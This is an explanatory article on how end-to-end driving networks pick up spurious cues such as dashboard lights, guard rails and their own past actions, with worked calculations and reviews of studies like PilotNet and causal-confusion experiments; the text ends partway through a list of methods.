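# Spurious cues in end-to-end driving models: how dataset artefacts shape learned driving and how to detect them

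## How end-to-end driving models learn and what counts as a spurious cue

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns data from a car's sensors, mostly camera images, directly into steering and speed commands or a short path. Engineers train the whole network at once for that task. The older, modular approach uses separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will move, plan a path, and operate the steering and brakes. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes drawbacks of both designs. In a modular system, engineers can trace a mistake to the program that made it, but anything the object detector leaves out never reaches the planner. An end-to-end network can use everything in the image, but it produces few intermediate results to inspect.

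End-to-end driving is an old idea that reached ordinary cars only recently. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, an early network that steered a test vehicle along public roads, to current models that generate whole future scenes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the turning point for ordinary cars to 2024, when Tesla replaced the hand-written rules in its driving software with a single network.

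A network trained this way can match a good driver's recorded actions by using cues that merely accompany good driving, such as the car's own speed, a marker on the planned route or a building beside the road. It then drives badly wherever those cues no longer predict the right action.

### Learning by imitation

Most end-to-end models start from imitation learning. An expert, either a person or a program, drives while the car records the sensor data and the expert's actions. For example, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) collected about 14 hours of driving data in CARLA, a free driving simulator they introduced in the paper *CARLA*. For each moment, the dataset holds an image from a forward-facing camera, a command (follow the lane, or go straight, left or right at the next intersection) and the driver's steering, throttle and brake actions.

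Training adjusts the weights of a network π to minimise the error ℓ(π(o_t), a_t) between its output for each observation o_t and the expert's recorded action a_t, averaged over all recorded moments t. The trained network in effect estimates P(action | observation), for example how often the expert braked in recorded moments that looked like the current one.

As Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck*, most recent models predict a path, which a separate controller turns into steering and pedal positions. These models are fitted the same way. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly add a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the network with rewards for safe and smooth driving, but in the first stage the network still learns to copy human drivers.

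The error measure scores only actions, so two rules that give the same actions on the recorded frames receive the same score, even if they use different parts of the image. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) makes the general point that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces.

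The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test the network on data held back from training. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that uses the wrong feature, because that feature is normally present in the held-back data too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers changed the layout, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had used position.

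### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard driving illustration. In it, two identical networks learn from the same drives. Network A sees images that include the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. A small light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Both networks reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

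That rule fits the data well. Suppose a typical stop lasts three seconds and the recorder saves ten frames a second. "Brake if the light is on" is then right for 29 of the 30 braking frames, because the driver was already braking a moment before each of them. The rule misses the first frame, in which the driver has just noticed a pedestrian and the light is still dark, and it is wrong once more when the driver releases the brake. These two mistakes add little to the average error, although the first frame is the only one in which the driver had to decide to stop.

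The rule fails once the network controls the brake, because the light stays dark until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on. Tampuu and colleagues describe the wider problem, which engineers call distribution shift. The network learns from recordings of situations that the expert's driving produced, but on the road it meets situations that its own driving produces. A cue that matched the right action only because of how the expert drove can then stop matching it.

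De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, though "causal confusion", the phrase in their title, became the more common name. An imitator mistakes something that accompanies or follows the expert's action for its cause. The telltale sign is that the imitator drives worse when given more information. The dashboard example is only an illustration, but the paper reproduces the pattern in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input.

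### Observing a cue and setting it

Many cues like the brake light fit a simple causal diagram. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one with three variables. C is the scene context, which includes weather, road layout, traffic density and the habits of whoever collected the data. S is what the car perceives, and Y is the driving that follows. An arrow runs from S to Y because drivers respond to what is in front of them. Arrows also run from C to S and from C to Y because the context affects both what there is to perceive and how people drive. C is therefore a confounder, meaning that it creates a correlation between S and Y that does not come from S influencing Y. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a naive program could conclude that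 higher prices sell more tickets.

P(Y | S) is how often the driver did Y in the recorded moments when S had a given value. P(Y | do(S)) is how often the driver would do Y if someone set S to that value and changed nothing else. The two probabilities differ in the dashboard example. P(brake | light on) is close to one, but switching the light on by hand does not change the expert's braking.

An invented example with numbers may help. Say that a fifth of all frames come from the approach to a busy junction, where the expert brakes in 80% of frames, and the rest from open road, where the expert brakes in 10%. A certain shopfront is in view in 90% of the junction frames and 10% of the others, and no driver pays it any attention. Then the expert brakes in about 58% of the frames with the shopfront and about 12% of the frames without it. To a network fitting P(Y | S), the shopfront is an excellent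 predictor. To find the effect of setting it, one averages over contexts at their overall frequency, whatever contexts the shopfront happens to appear in:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_c P(Y | S = s, C = c) · P(C = c)

With the shopfront this gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. Without it the sum is the same, so putting up or removing the shopfront would change nothing.

The camera image also includes the junction, so a network could learn the right rule from these frames. The diagram shows why the wrong rule also scores well, but not that a network must adopt it.

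The formula is also hard to apply. Nobody records C in full, so *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose training method builds on this formula, replaces C with clusters of the network's own internal features. The problem would be harder still if the shopfront stood at every junction and nowhere else, because no frame would show one without the other and the sum would contain terms for which there is no data. Guo and colleagues argue that when a coincidence holds across all the training environments, statistics from the training data alone cannot separate the true cause from the feature that accompanies it. Separating them requires something from outside the data, either knowledge of roads or an experiment.

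### Artefacts, spurious cues and context cues

A cue is any input feature that helps predict the expert's action. It is spurious if it correlates with the right action in the data but is not a reason for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to a task. Given the features that are relevant to solving the task as intended, any correlation between some other feature and the answer is spurious. A shortcut appears only when a trained model relies on such a correlation, so finding a spurious cue in the data does not prove that a particular network relies on it. Some recent work, such as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), treats shortcut learning and causal confusion as one phenomenon, but it is useful to distinguish them. A shortcut is any learned rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the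 cue no longer accompanies the right action. Causal confusion is the particular way an imitator learns such a rule.

A dataset artefact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, simulated, labelled or selected the data. It is different from a spurious cue, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark paper, reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of street recordings, are plain straight driving. That imbalance is an artefact, but it is not a feature of any image. It does harm indirectly, because a model can score well by carrying on as before. The brake light is a spurious cue that does not result from careless collection, since any car with such a light would produce it. The shopfront could be both an artefact and a spurious cue if the recording cars happened to pass the same junction every day.

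Context cues are not hazards themselves, but a careful driver uses them to anticipate hazards. Slowing down is right near a school sign or a parked bus that hides the pavement, even if there are no children on the road and nobody is behind the bus. Tampuu and colleagues mention a hidden car revealed at night by its headlights reflecting off other objects, and they count the ability to use such hints as an advantage of end-to-end networks.

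In its strict statistical sense, "spurious" covers every correlation that is not causal, which is too broad to define a spurious cue. Bell and Wang point out that some non-causal correlations are stable and useful. For example, the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be, because the moon affects both. Very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm.

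For driving, a workable test is whether the cue carries information about hazards or rules that would still hold on roads outside the dataset. By this test, the shopfront is a spurious cue but the school sign is not. Guo and colleagues use a narrower test, based on whether the object can physically affect the car's decision. This works well for a distant parked object, but applied strictly it would also make the school sign spurious, since the sign is a fixed object beside the road like the shopfront. The same object can also be a valid cue or a spurious one, depending on why the network responds to it. A network may slow for a parked bus because the bus blocks the view, or because buses in the recordings usually stood near places where the expert was braking anyway. These explanations can be distinguished only in scenes where just one of them applies, such as when a bus is behind a barrier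 on the far side of a divided road.

### Road understanding has two sides

Here, "road understanding" means responding to changes in the road and traffic that matter and ignoring changes that do not, both of which can be tested. A test needs to check both, because a network that never reacts to anything would still ignore irrelevant shopfronts, and one that brakes at everything would still brake for every pedestrian.

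Tang and colleagues describe a cue that fails on both counts. If the other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a network may learn to slow down for the intersection rather than for the braking car. It then slows at empty intersections and reacts late when a car ahead brakes elsewhere.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the network's output with a recording. The output does not affect the next frame, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the network's actions determine what it receives next, so a small drift to the left carries over into the next frame. Closed-loop testing takes place mostly in simulation, for safety.

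Four names recur in this field:

- nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 real street scenes of 20 seconds each, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. They made it for detecting and tracking objects; driving researchers later adopted it for open-loop tests, usually measuring the distance between the predicted and the recorded path.
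- NAVSIM also uses real recordings, but filters out scenes that a car could handle by simply holding its speed and direction. The network plans once, and a simple simulation then follows that plan for four seconds while the other road users move as they did in the recording.
- CARLA is the simulator already mentioned, with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather that researchers can alter at will.
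- Bench2Drive, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bench2Drive*, is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call it the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving.

The choice of test matters. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant relation between distance from the recorded path and Bench2Drive scores, but NAVSIM's score correlated strongly with them in a sample of eight models.

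In the brake-light case, an open-loop test rewards the shortcut because the light stays in step with the expert's braking, while a closed-loop test exposes it the first time the car must brake for a pedestrian. A closed-loop test can still miss a shortcut based on scenery if the training and test routes share a regularity, for example because the same simulator places the same objects near the same hazards. The test software can also hide a weakness. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes discards the network's steering and aims the car at the target point, a position ahead on the planned route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

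## Why a task with few inputs and outputs favours spurious cues

The best-known narrow driving task is that of PilotNet, a network that engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA began developing in 2015. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the early version, which on the road received one image from a front-facing camera and returned one number, the steering angle. Adaptive cruise control handled the speed, and a human took over at intersections because the network had no route information. For training, the engineers added cameras to the left and right of the central one. Images from these side cameras look as if the car had drifted sideways, and the engineers paired them with steering values that would bring it back to the middle of the lane. After training on a few hours of human driving, the network could steer in the centre lane of a New Jersey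 motorway for about 10 km between interventions.

"Few inputs" here means few kinds of input, since a single image already contains many numbers. Early PilotNet images measured 209 by 65 pixels in three colours, so the model received 40,755 numbers for each one it output. Tampuu and colleagues point out that inputs of this size contain plenty of spurious correlations. An hour of video at ten frames a second would supply only 36,000 steering values, so even a weighted sum of the pixel values could fit all of them in infinitely many ways.

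More hours of driving would remove the ambiguity that comes from limited data, but they would not separate two things that always move together in the image, such as the lane markings and a guard rail. The steering value also doesn't record why the driver turned. Five degrees to the left is the same label whether the road bends, a parked van blocks the lane or the driver is avoiding a pothole.

The PilotNet team may have run into this at a trade show in Las Vegas in 2017. They had tuned the car with recordings from the demonstration course. Shortly before the opening, new fencing and banners went up around the course, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with different lighting and objects at the edge of the track fixed the problem. The network had probably been using the old fencing as a guide, but nobody tested the fencing on its own. A change from rain to sunshine had also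 already made the driving worse.

### A guard rail that predicts the bend

A small calculation shows why training can favour such a cue. Suppose the correct steering value equals the road's curvature, c, which has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. The network has two readings of c, with independent noise. The lane markings give r, with noise of variance 0.25, because they are worn and hard to see at a distance. A guard rail beside the road gives g, with noise of variance only 0.05, because it is tall and bright. The network steers by a weighted sum, w_r·r + w_g·g, and training sets the weights to minimise the mean squared error.

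The best weight for each reading is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance. The road has precision 4 and the rail 20. The curvature's own variance adds 1, for a total of 25. The weights are 4/25 = 0.16 on the road and 20/25 = 0.80 on the rail, and the error is 1/25 = 0.04. A rule that used only the road would have an error of 1/5 = 0.20. Training leads the model to rely on the rail because using it cuts the error to a fifth, and using it would also reduce the error on held-out frames from the same roads.

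Now let the car reach a place where the rail follows a property boundary instead of the road. The rail varies as much as before, with variance 1.05, but its shape has nothing to do with c. The error becomes

(1 − 0.16)² × 1 + 0.16² × 0.25 + 0.80² × 1.05 ≈ 0.71 + 0.01 + 0.67 ≈ 1.38.

The first term is the part of each bend that the network misses because it gives the road so little weight, and the last is the error the rail adds by pulling the car off course. A car that never steered would have an error of 1.0. The road-only rule would still have an error of 0.20, since it never used the rail.

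The same method gives the results for some variations:

| Training condition | Weight on road | Weight on rail | Error where the rail follows the road | Error where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| Road harder to see (noise 1) | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.78 |
| Road easier to see (noise 0.05) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rail cropped out of the image | 0.80 | none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
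| Rail unrelated to the road in a tenth of training frames | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Blurring the road shifts almost all the weight to the rail but raises the error on ordinary recordings by less than 0.01, so an open-loop test would hardly detect the change. The last row shows that training cuts the rail's weight nearly in half if the rail is misleading in only one frame in ten. A narrow task is therefore much less risky when the data include enough places where the cue and the road disagree.

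A real network is not a weighted sum of two readings, and it may rely on whichever feature is easier to extract, even if that feature is less accurate. But the calculation shows that training can produce a shortcut even when nothing is wrong with it, because here the shortcut gives the best possible fit to the training data.

### Narrow inputs can hide the road or remove the cue

Cropping or shrinking the image can help or harm, depending on what it removes. In the table, it does harm when it blurs the road and helps when it cuts out the rail.

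PilotNet's input images had such low resolution that a motorway exit some way ahead was barely visible. The full moon would have been two pixels wide. The predicted path sometimes swerved just before an exit. Bojarski and colleagues resampled the image to give distant parts of the road up to twice the horizontal and eight times the vertical resolution, which required 70% more computation. In a simulator built from recorded video, the distance between failures rose by about half, and in road tests the car stopped swerving at exits. This is good evidence that the network needed to see the exit, but it doesn't show whether the network had been relying on some other cue or simply guessing.

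Cropping the camera image may help by removing spurious cues. DAVE, the small radio-controlled car from which PilotNet descends, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low in the sky. PilotNet's images end at the horizon, which removes the sky.

Better evidence comes from a network with a much wider view. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) combined images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above, divided into 100 by 100 cells. The planner, the part of the network that chooses the path and speed, could draw on any cell. To restrict it, they masked the outer fifth of the cells on each side and compressed the rest into blocks of four by four, leaving 375 blocks in place of 10,000 cells.

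On the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, the success rate rose from 36.36% to 57.43%, while the open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. Compressing further, with blocks of five by five cells, reduced the success rate to 40.91% and raised the open-loop error to 1.73 metres, presumably because the planner lost detail it needed.

Holtz and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted planner had memorised landmarks from the training routes. When they applied the mask only during the test to the network trained with the full map, its success rate rose to 41.37%. The weights were the same, so the planner must have been using something in the outer cells that made its driving worse. The test doesn't identify what that was, but it could have been a landmark, or irrelevant detail that interfered with its planning, since networks of this type are known to have trouble finding the relevant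 items in long inputs.

The benefit was smaller on real recordings. On NAVSIM, removing the mask lowered the score from 86.6 to 85.9, and removing the compression lowered it to 85.6. Holtz and colleagues chose the mask to suit CARLA's maps and warn that the method may not transfer to fast motorways, where driving requires a longer view of the road. The method also did not remove every suspected shortcut. Their final model ran a red light in 19% of its failed runs. In one, the car drove off while the light was still red, as soon as some pedestrians had finished crossing. An expert often starts moving after pedestrians have crossed, so this looks like causal confusion.

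These results count against a simple link between few inputs and spurious cues, because the unrestricted planner had six cameras and still appears to have learned shortcuts. Before removing part of an input, an engineer needs to know which part contains the information the action should depend on.

### Predicting a path instead of a steering angle

A network can predict a whole path from the same spurious cue that it uses to predict one steering angle, as the guard-rail example shows. On a gentle bend of constant curvature c, a point on the path at distance d lies about c·d²/2 to the side, so the sideways offsets of twenty such points are all multiples of c. Least squares would give each of them the same proportions of road and rail as before, so the longer output would not discourage the shortcut. Extra outputs help only if they require information that the spurious cue cannot supply, such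 as where the bend ends when the rail stops short of that point.

The PilotNet team switched to predicting a path for other reasons. The path that a steering angle produces depends on the car's dimensions and the slope and surface of the road. A predicted path also shows the car's planned movement, and engineers can combine it with maps or a separate obstacle detector.

*Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving* (Aidla, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, compared two types of output on a real car. Aidla trained six single-camera networks similar to PilotNet on recordings from Estonian rally tracks, mostly narrow gravel roads. Three predicted the steering angle, and three predicted a row of points five metres apart, which a simple controller turned into steering. Each network then drove a 10 km track in both directions at half the human driver's speed, with a safety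 driver ready to take over.

The steering networks needed 40 interventions in about 60 km, or one every 1,488 metres, while the path networks needed 24 over a similar distance, or one every 2,506 metres. The path networks were also more than a metre from the human driver's line only 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the steering networks. On recordings, however, the steering networks did better, with an average error of 7.17 degrees compared with 11.04 degrees for the path networks, although the second figure includes any error that the controller added.

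The path networks did considerably better on the road, but the form of their output may not explain all of the advantage. The steering networks needed 18, 12 and 10 interventions and the path networks 6, 10 and 8, so the worst path network only matched the best steering network. One network in each group had trained on recordings of the test track, but a gap remains when those two networks are excluded (30 interventions against 16). Differences in training are a bigger problem for the comparison. Aidla chose the training method that worked best for each output in short trial drives. The path networks were trained on sharp turns more often, while the steering networks started with pretrained weights for turning at crossroads.

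The steering and path networks made similar mistakes. Five of the six networks turned off towards an excavation site because the side road looked more important than the main one. One steering network headed for a stone wall whose texture and shadow resembled a road, and one path network mistook a tree for a continuation of the road. Aidla found it hard to tell how much planning ahead had helped, and did not measure whether either kind of network relied less on spurious cues.

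The form of a path can matter more than the number of points in it. Many networks predict where the car will be after half a second, one second and so on. If the expert sometimes waits at a junction and sometimes drives straight through, those positions differ even though the route is the same, and a network that predicts their average learns steering poorly. Holtz and colleagues compared this format with one that separates the route, marked at fixed distances, from a target speed. In networks that predict a single plan, the separated format reduced the rate of failures caused by wrong path planning from 0.185 to 0.055 and raised the success rate from 51.7% to 57.4%. The improvement came from clearer training labels. Holtz and colleagues did not test whether the format also changed which parts of the scene the planner used.

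PilotNet later provided a clear example of a path-predicting network with a shortcut. Besides using the side cameras, the engineers created off-centre training images by warping recorded ones as if the ground were perfectly flat. This warping distorts anything that stands above the ground, such as a lamp post, and the distortion reveals how far the view has been shifted. The label at that time was the human driver's path, so for a shifted image the network had to undo exactly the shift that the distortion revealed.

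The team's simulator warped recorded video in the same way, so the cue worked there too. In 2019 the simulator scores kept rising, but driving on real roads became less stable. The engineers got a hint of the cause when networks trained only to stay in lane changed lanes perfectly in the simulator, in recordings where the human driver had changed lanes.

To test the idea, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same motorway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. In simulation, a network that follows the lane should drive in the same position both times, while one that relies on the distortions should drift towards the human's position. Their score is the share of the human's sideways offset that the network reproduces, so a network that drives half a metre off-centre when the human was off by a metre scores 50%.

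Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50%. Unlike an ordinary steering error, this score measures reliance on one particular spurious cue. The engineers then replaced that label with the lane centre, as marked by people. Human drivers wander around the centre by about 20 cm, so the distortion no longer gave the exact correction. The new networks scored below 5% and drove very well on the road. Both sets of networks predicted a path, but their scores differed because the distortion predicted the human's path better than it predicted the lane centre.

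### Adding perception tasks

Extra outputs can also ask about something other than the car's motion. An auxiliary task requires the network to mark the other vehicles, for example, or to label each part of the scene as road, pavement or building. Training then minimises a combined error such as

L = L_plan + λ₁·L_objects + λ₂·L_scene,

where the λs set the importance of each extra task. All the outputs draw on the same early layers, so those layers must now represent the road and traffic even if a guard rail would have been enough for steering.

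However, only the planning error trains the final layers that turn these shared features into a path, and those layers can still use the rail. In the guard-rail example, suppose that an extra task of tracing the lane markings lowers the road noise from 0.25 to 0.05. The network then gives road and rail equal weight, and its error where the rail misleads falls from 1.38 to 0.52. A network that used the clearer view of the road and ignored the rail would have an error of only 0.05.

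In early experiments, richer training signals improved accuracy. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks*, argued that steering angles alone are too weak a signal for training a deep network. They also trained their network to imitate the internal features of two existing networks, one that labels the objects in an image and one that estimates motion between frames. The mean steering error fell from 1.71 to 1.62 on one set of recordings and from 0.80 to 0.70 on another. Pretraining the network to label objects and then training it to steer barely helped (1.7147 to 1.7125 on the first set), which Hou and colleagues attributed partly to differences between the two datasets.

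*Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger effect. Removing the object labels from the system raised its steering error in simulation from 1.23 to 2.26 degrees. Failures per 10 km rose from 1.1 to 3.2 on a suburban track and from 2.6 to 7.6 on a mountain track. The training track ran through a desert, so the scenery on both of these tracks was unfamiliar. Despite the title, however, the system received the object labels as an extra input, along with the image and the previous steering angle, which can itself become a shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of extra outputs.

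Recent results vary widely. *PRIX*, a camera-based model from 2025, gained a great deal. *PRIX* (2025) reports these scores on the first version of NAVSIM, which combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress:

| Training tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning only | 70.4 |
| Planning and locating other road users | 82.3 |
| Planning and labelling the scene | 85.7 |
| Planning, locating and labelling | 86.9 |
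| All of these, and classifying the road users | 87.8 |

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a much smaller effect with TransFuser, an established driving model. On the second version of NAVSIM, TransFuser scored 83.6 with auxiliary perception tasks and 82.6 without them. They then trained it to match the internal features of large vision models, much as Hou and colleagues had done with smaller networks. The auxiliary tasks made almost no difference with the best vision model (89.3 with them, 89.1 without), but still added 2.4 points with the least helpful one. Their highest-scoring planner, at 92.3, used no auxiliary perception tasks.

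The two studies used different planners and versions of the score, so their gains are not directly comparable. Perception tasks plausibly help most when the network has no other source of good visual features. TransFuser's score fell to 82.0 when Zhang and colleagues used a vision model with random weights as the target, so the benefit came from what the vision models had learned, not merely from having an additional target.

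Doing better on an auxiliary task does not guarantee better planning either. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) tested a pretraining method with two main components. Removing either one improved several measures of map and motion prediction, but made the planned path less accurate and increased its collision rate. Holtz and colleagues kept object detection as an auxiliary task but dropped the others, which had not clearly improved results in early closed-loop tests.

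Nearly all these comparisons measure accuracy or driving quality. None of the auxiliary-task experiments changed a spurious cue while keeping the road the same, so none shows whether the extra tasks reduced reliance on the cue. A higher score is weak evidence that they did. In the guard-rail example, the harm from a misleading rail can be reduced by making the road easier to see, which lowers the error on ordinary recordings, or by removing the rail, which raises that error fivefold. A direct test would train the same network with and without the extra task, then compare how much each version's steering changes when only the rail changes.

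## Checking the data for cues in the car's own speed and past actions

The most studied spurious cue in driving is the driver's own last action. Drivers change their controls slowly relative to the recording frame rate, so their current action is usually the same as it was a tenth of a second ago. A network can pick up this cue from past actions, the car's speed or a few consecutive camera images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called the resulting failure the copycat problem.

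### Why copying scores well

A hypothetical recording has 10,000 frames, each labelled "brake on" or "brake off". The brake changes state 200 times, with 100 onsets, where the driver starts to brake, and 100 releases. One rule predicts each frame's state by repeating the last recorded one. Another uses only the camera image and is right 95% of the time, both at onsets and elsewhere.

| Rule | Frames right | Accuracy | Onsets caught |
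|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last state | 9,800 | 98% | 0 of 100 |
| Read the scene | 9,500 | 95% | 95 of 100 |

Training that minimises the average error favours the first rule, although a car that followed it would never start to brake.

A network with both kinds of input could combine them, but in this example the scene adds little. The two rules disagree in 680 frames. The scene reader is right in the 190 where the brake changed and wrong in the 490 where it didn't. Following the scene reader whenever the rules disagree would therefore correct 190 errors and add 490. A real network can do somewhat better because some scenes are clearer than others, and it could learn to depart from the last action only when a pedestrian is close and easy to see.

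Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that copying the previous action has a lower training error than the network that would drive best whenever the share of frames in which the action changes (here 2%) is smaller than that network's error (here 5%). They note that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other network might both drive well and fit the data better than copying does.

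The condition still helps show what makes the cue stronger or weaker. At ten frames a second, the invented recording lasts about 17 minutes. At two frames a second, it would have 2,000 frames but still 200 changes, provided that each press and release of the brake lasted at least half a second. Copying would then be right only 90% of the time, which is worse than reading the scene. Night-time or heavy rain would make the cue stronger, because they make the scene harder to read.

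Frame weights matter too. If every change frame counts w times in training, copying has a total error of 200w and scene reading has 490 + 10w. These are equal at w ≈ 2.6, so a fairly modest extra weight on the change frames would favour scene reading.

### Measuring the cue in a dataset

The first step is to train a small network on the full driving model's labels without images, using only past actions and speed. The engineer then tests it on drives held back from training. It makes sense to train on past actions and speed separately as well as together, and to compare each result with the score for always choosing the most common action. If the small network does almost as well as the full model, the engineer can tell very little from the average error about whether the full model uses the images of the road.

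Wen and colleagues used a version of this in their 2021 paper. Their small network ψ, with two layers, received only past actions, and they recorded its error on each frame:

e_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)²

This took less than 15 minutes even for the largest dataset. In recordings from the CARLA simulator, the error peaked where the expert responded to something new, for example by slowing for a red light.

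These peaks also help to define a change frame for steering and throttle, which vary continuously. Counting any difference between successive values as a change would select every frame of a smooth turn, whereas the prediction error selects mainly the frames that past actions do not explain. But somebody should check a sample of these frames, because noisy labels are also hard to predict, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

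The second step is to score the full model separately on the change frames and on the rest. Braking onsets and releases also need separate scores, since missing an onset is usually more dangerous than missing a release. Wen and colleagues compared a CARLA network that received one image at a time with one that also received several earlier images. The network with the earlier images had a lower error on ordinary frames but a higher one on change frames. In heavy traffic, the network with the earlier images completed 33.0% of the test drives, while the single-image network completed 42.7%.

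The onset score can easily mislead if it credits braking that starts after the expert's. A copying rule starts braking one frame after the expert, as soon as the recording shows the brake on, so an allowance of even one frame would give it credit for all 100 onsets. An allowance of half a second, which may seem fair because people's reaction times vary, has the same problem. A stricter score counts only braking that begins no later than the expert's. Alternatively, the engineer can allow some delay but hold the past-action and speed inputs at their values from before the onset. This doesn't work for a network that receives a sequence of images, because the images show the car slowing down.

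For the same reason, deleting past actions from the inputs may not remove the cue. Wen and colleagues (2020) argued that copying arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover past actions from what it observes. Two successive observations may be enough. They trained networks on such pairs in six simulated robot tasks, without giving them the past actions directly, and then let each network control its robot. They used a second, small network to predict each action from the previous nine.

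In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. The larger this gap was, the worse the imitator tended to perform. In the later CARLA experiments, the network with earlier images was also easier to predict than the expert, with errors of 0.0097 and 0.0160 respectively.

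This test is convenient because it needs only a log of the model's own driving, but it can only suggest copying, not prove it. A network that minimises average error also smooths out random variation in the expert's actions, which would make its own actions more predictable even without copying.

### How an extra input made imitators worse

Researchers had reported for well over a decade that models trained by imitation could drive worse when given past observations. De Haan and colleagues, whose dashboard example appeared earlier, proposed a causal explanation. They tested it by adding the cue to tasks that imitation could already handle.

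The tasks were MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley), the hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the first two, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the list of numbers describing the current state, without marking which number it was. In the games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen. For comparison, they trained networks with the same design on the same demonstrations, but replaced the extra number with random noise in the first two tasks and used the original screens in the games.

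Both kinds of network had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they took control, the networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or failed completely. In Pong, the network that was given the previous action had lower error on held-out data but scored worse in the game.

de Haan and colleagues also drew attention to driving results that another group had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. That group trained two networks with the same design, and gave one of them the car's past positions.

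| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The confounder here is the previous state and action, which affect both what the imitator observes now and what the expert does next. As with the dashboard light, the correlation no longer holds once the imitator is driving.

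De Haan and colleagues tested whether statistical analysis of the recordings could identify the real causes of the expert's actions. They used MountainCar, with two real causes and the previous action added as an input. They measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action, first by itself and then given the previous state and action.

| Input | Information by itself (bits) | With the past known (bits) |
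|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

By itself, the spurious input looked more important than one of the real causes. Once the past was accounted for, all three inputs appeared almost irrelevant, because the past largely determines the present state in this task, so the inputs add little. A standard causal discovery algorithm would have classified all three as having no influence on the expert. The same problem should arise in driving, where the position of the car ahead a tenth of a second ago nearly determines its position now.

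Their solution was to experiment. A causal graph here is just a list of which inputs influence the expert's action, so n inputs give 2^n possible graphs. Training a separate network for each would be impractical. Instead, they trained one network f on inputs X with a random selection hidden each time:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

G is a row of ones and zeros, and multiplying the inputs by G sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives G, to indicate which inputs are missing. After training, choosing a value of G gives a driver that uses only the inputs marked with a one.

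They then looked for the best G in one of two ways:

- By running the policy, they chose a G, let the network perform the task, and recorded the total reward. A linear regression estimated how much each input added to or subtracted from the reward, and the next choice of G favoured the inputs that seemed to help.
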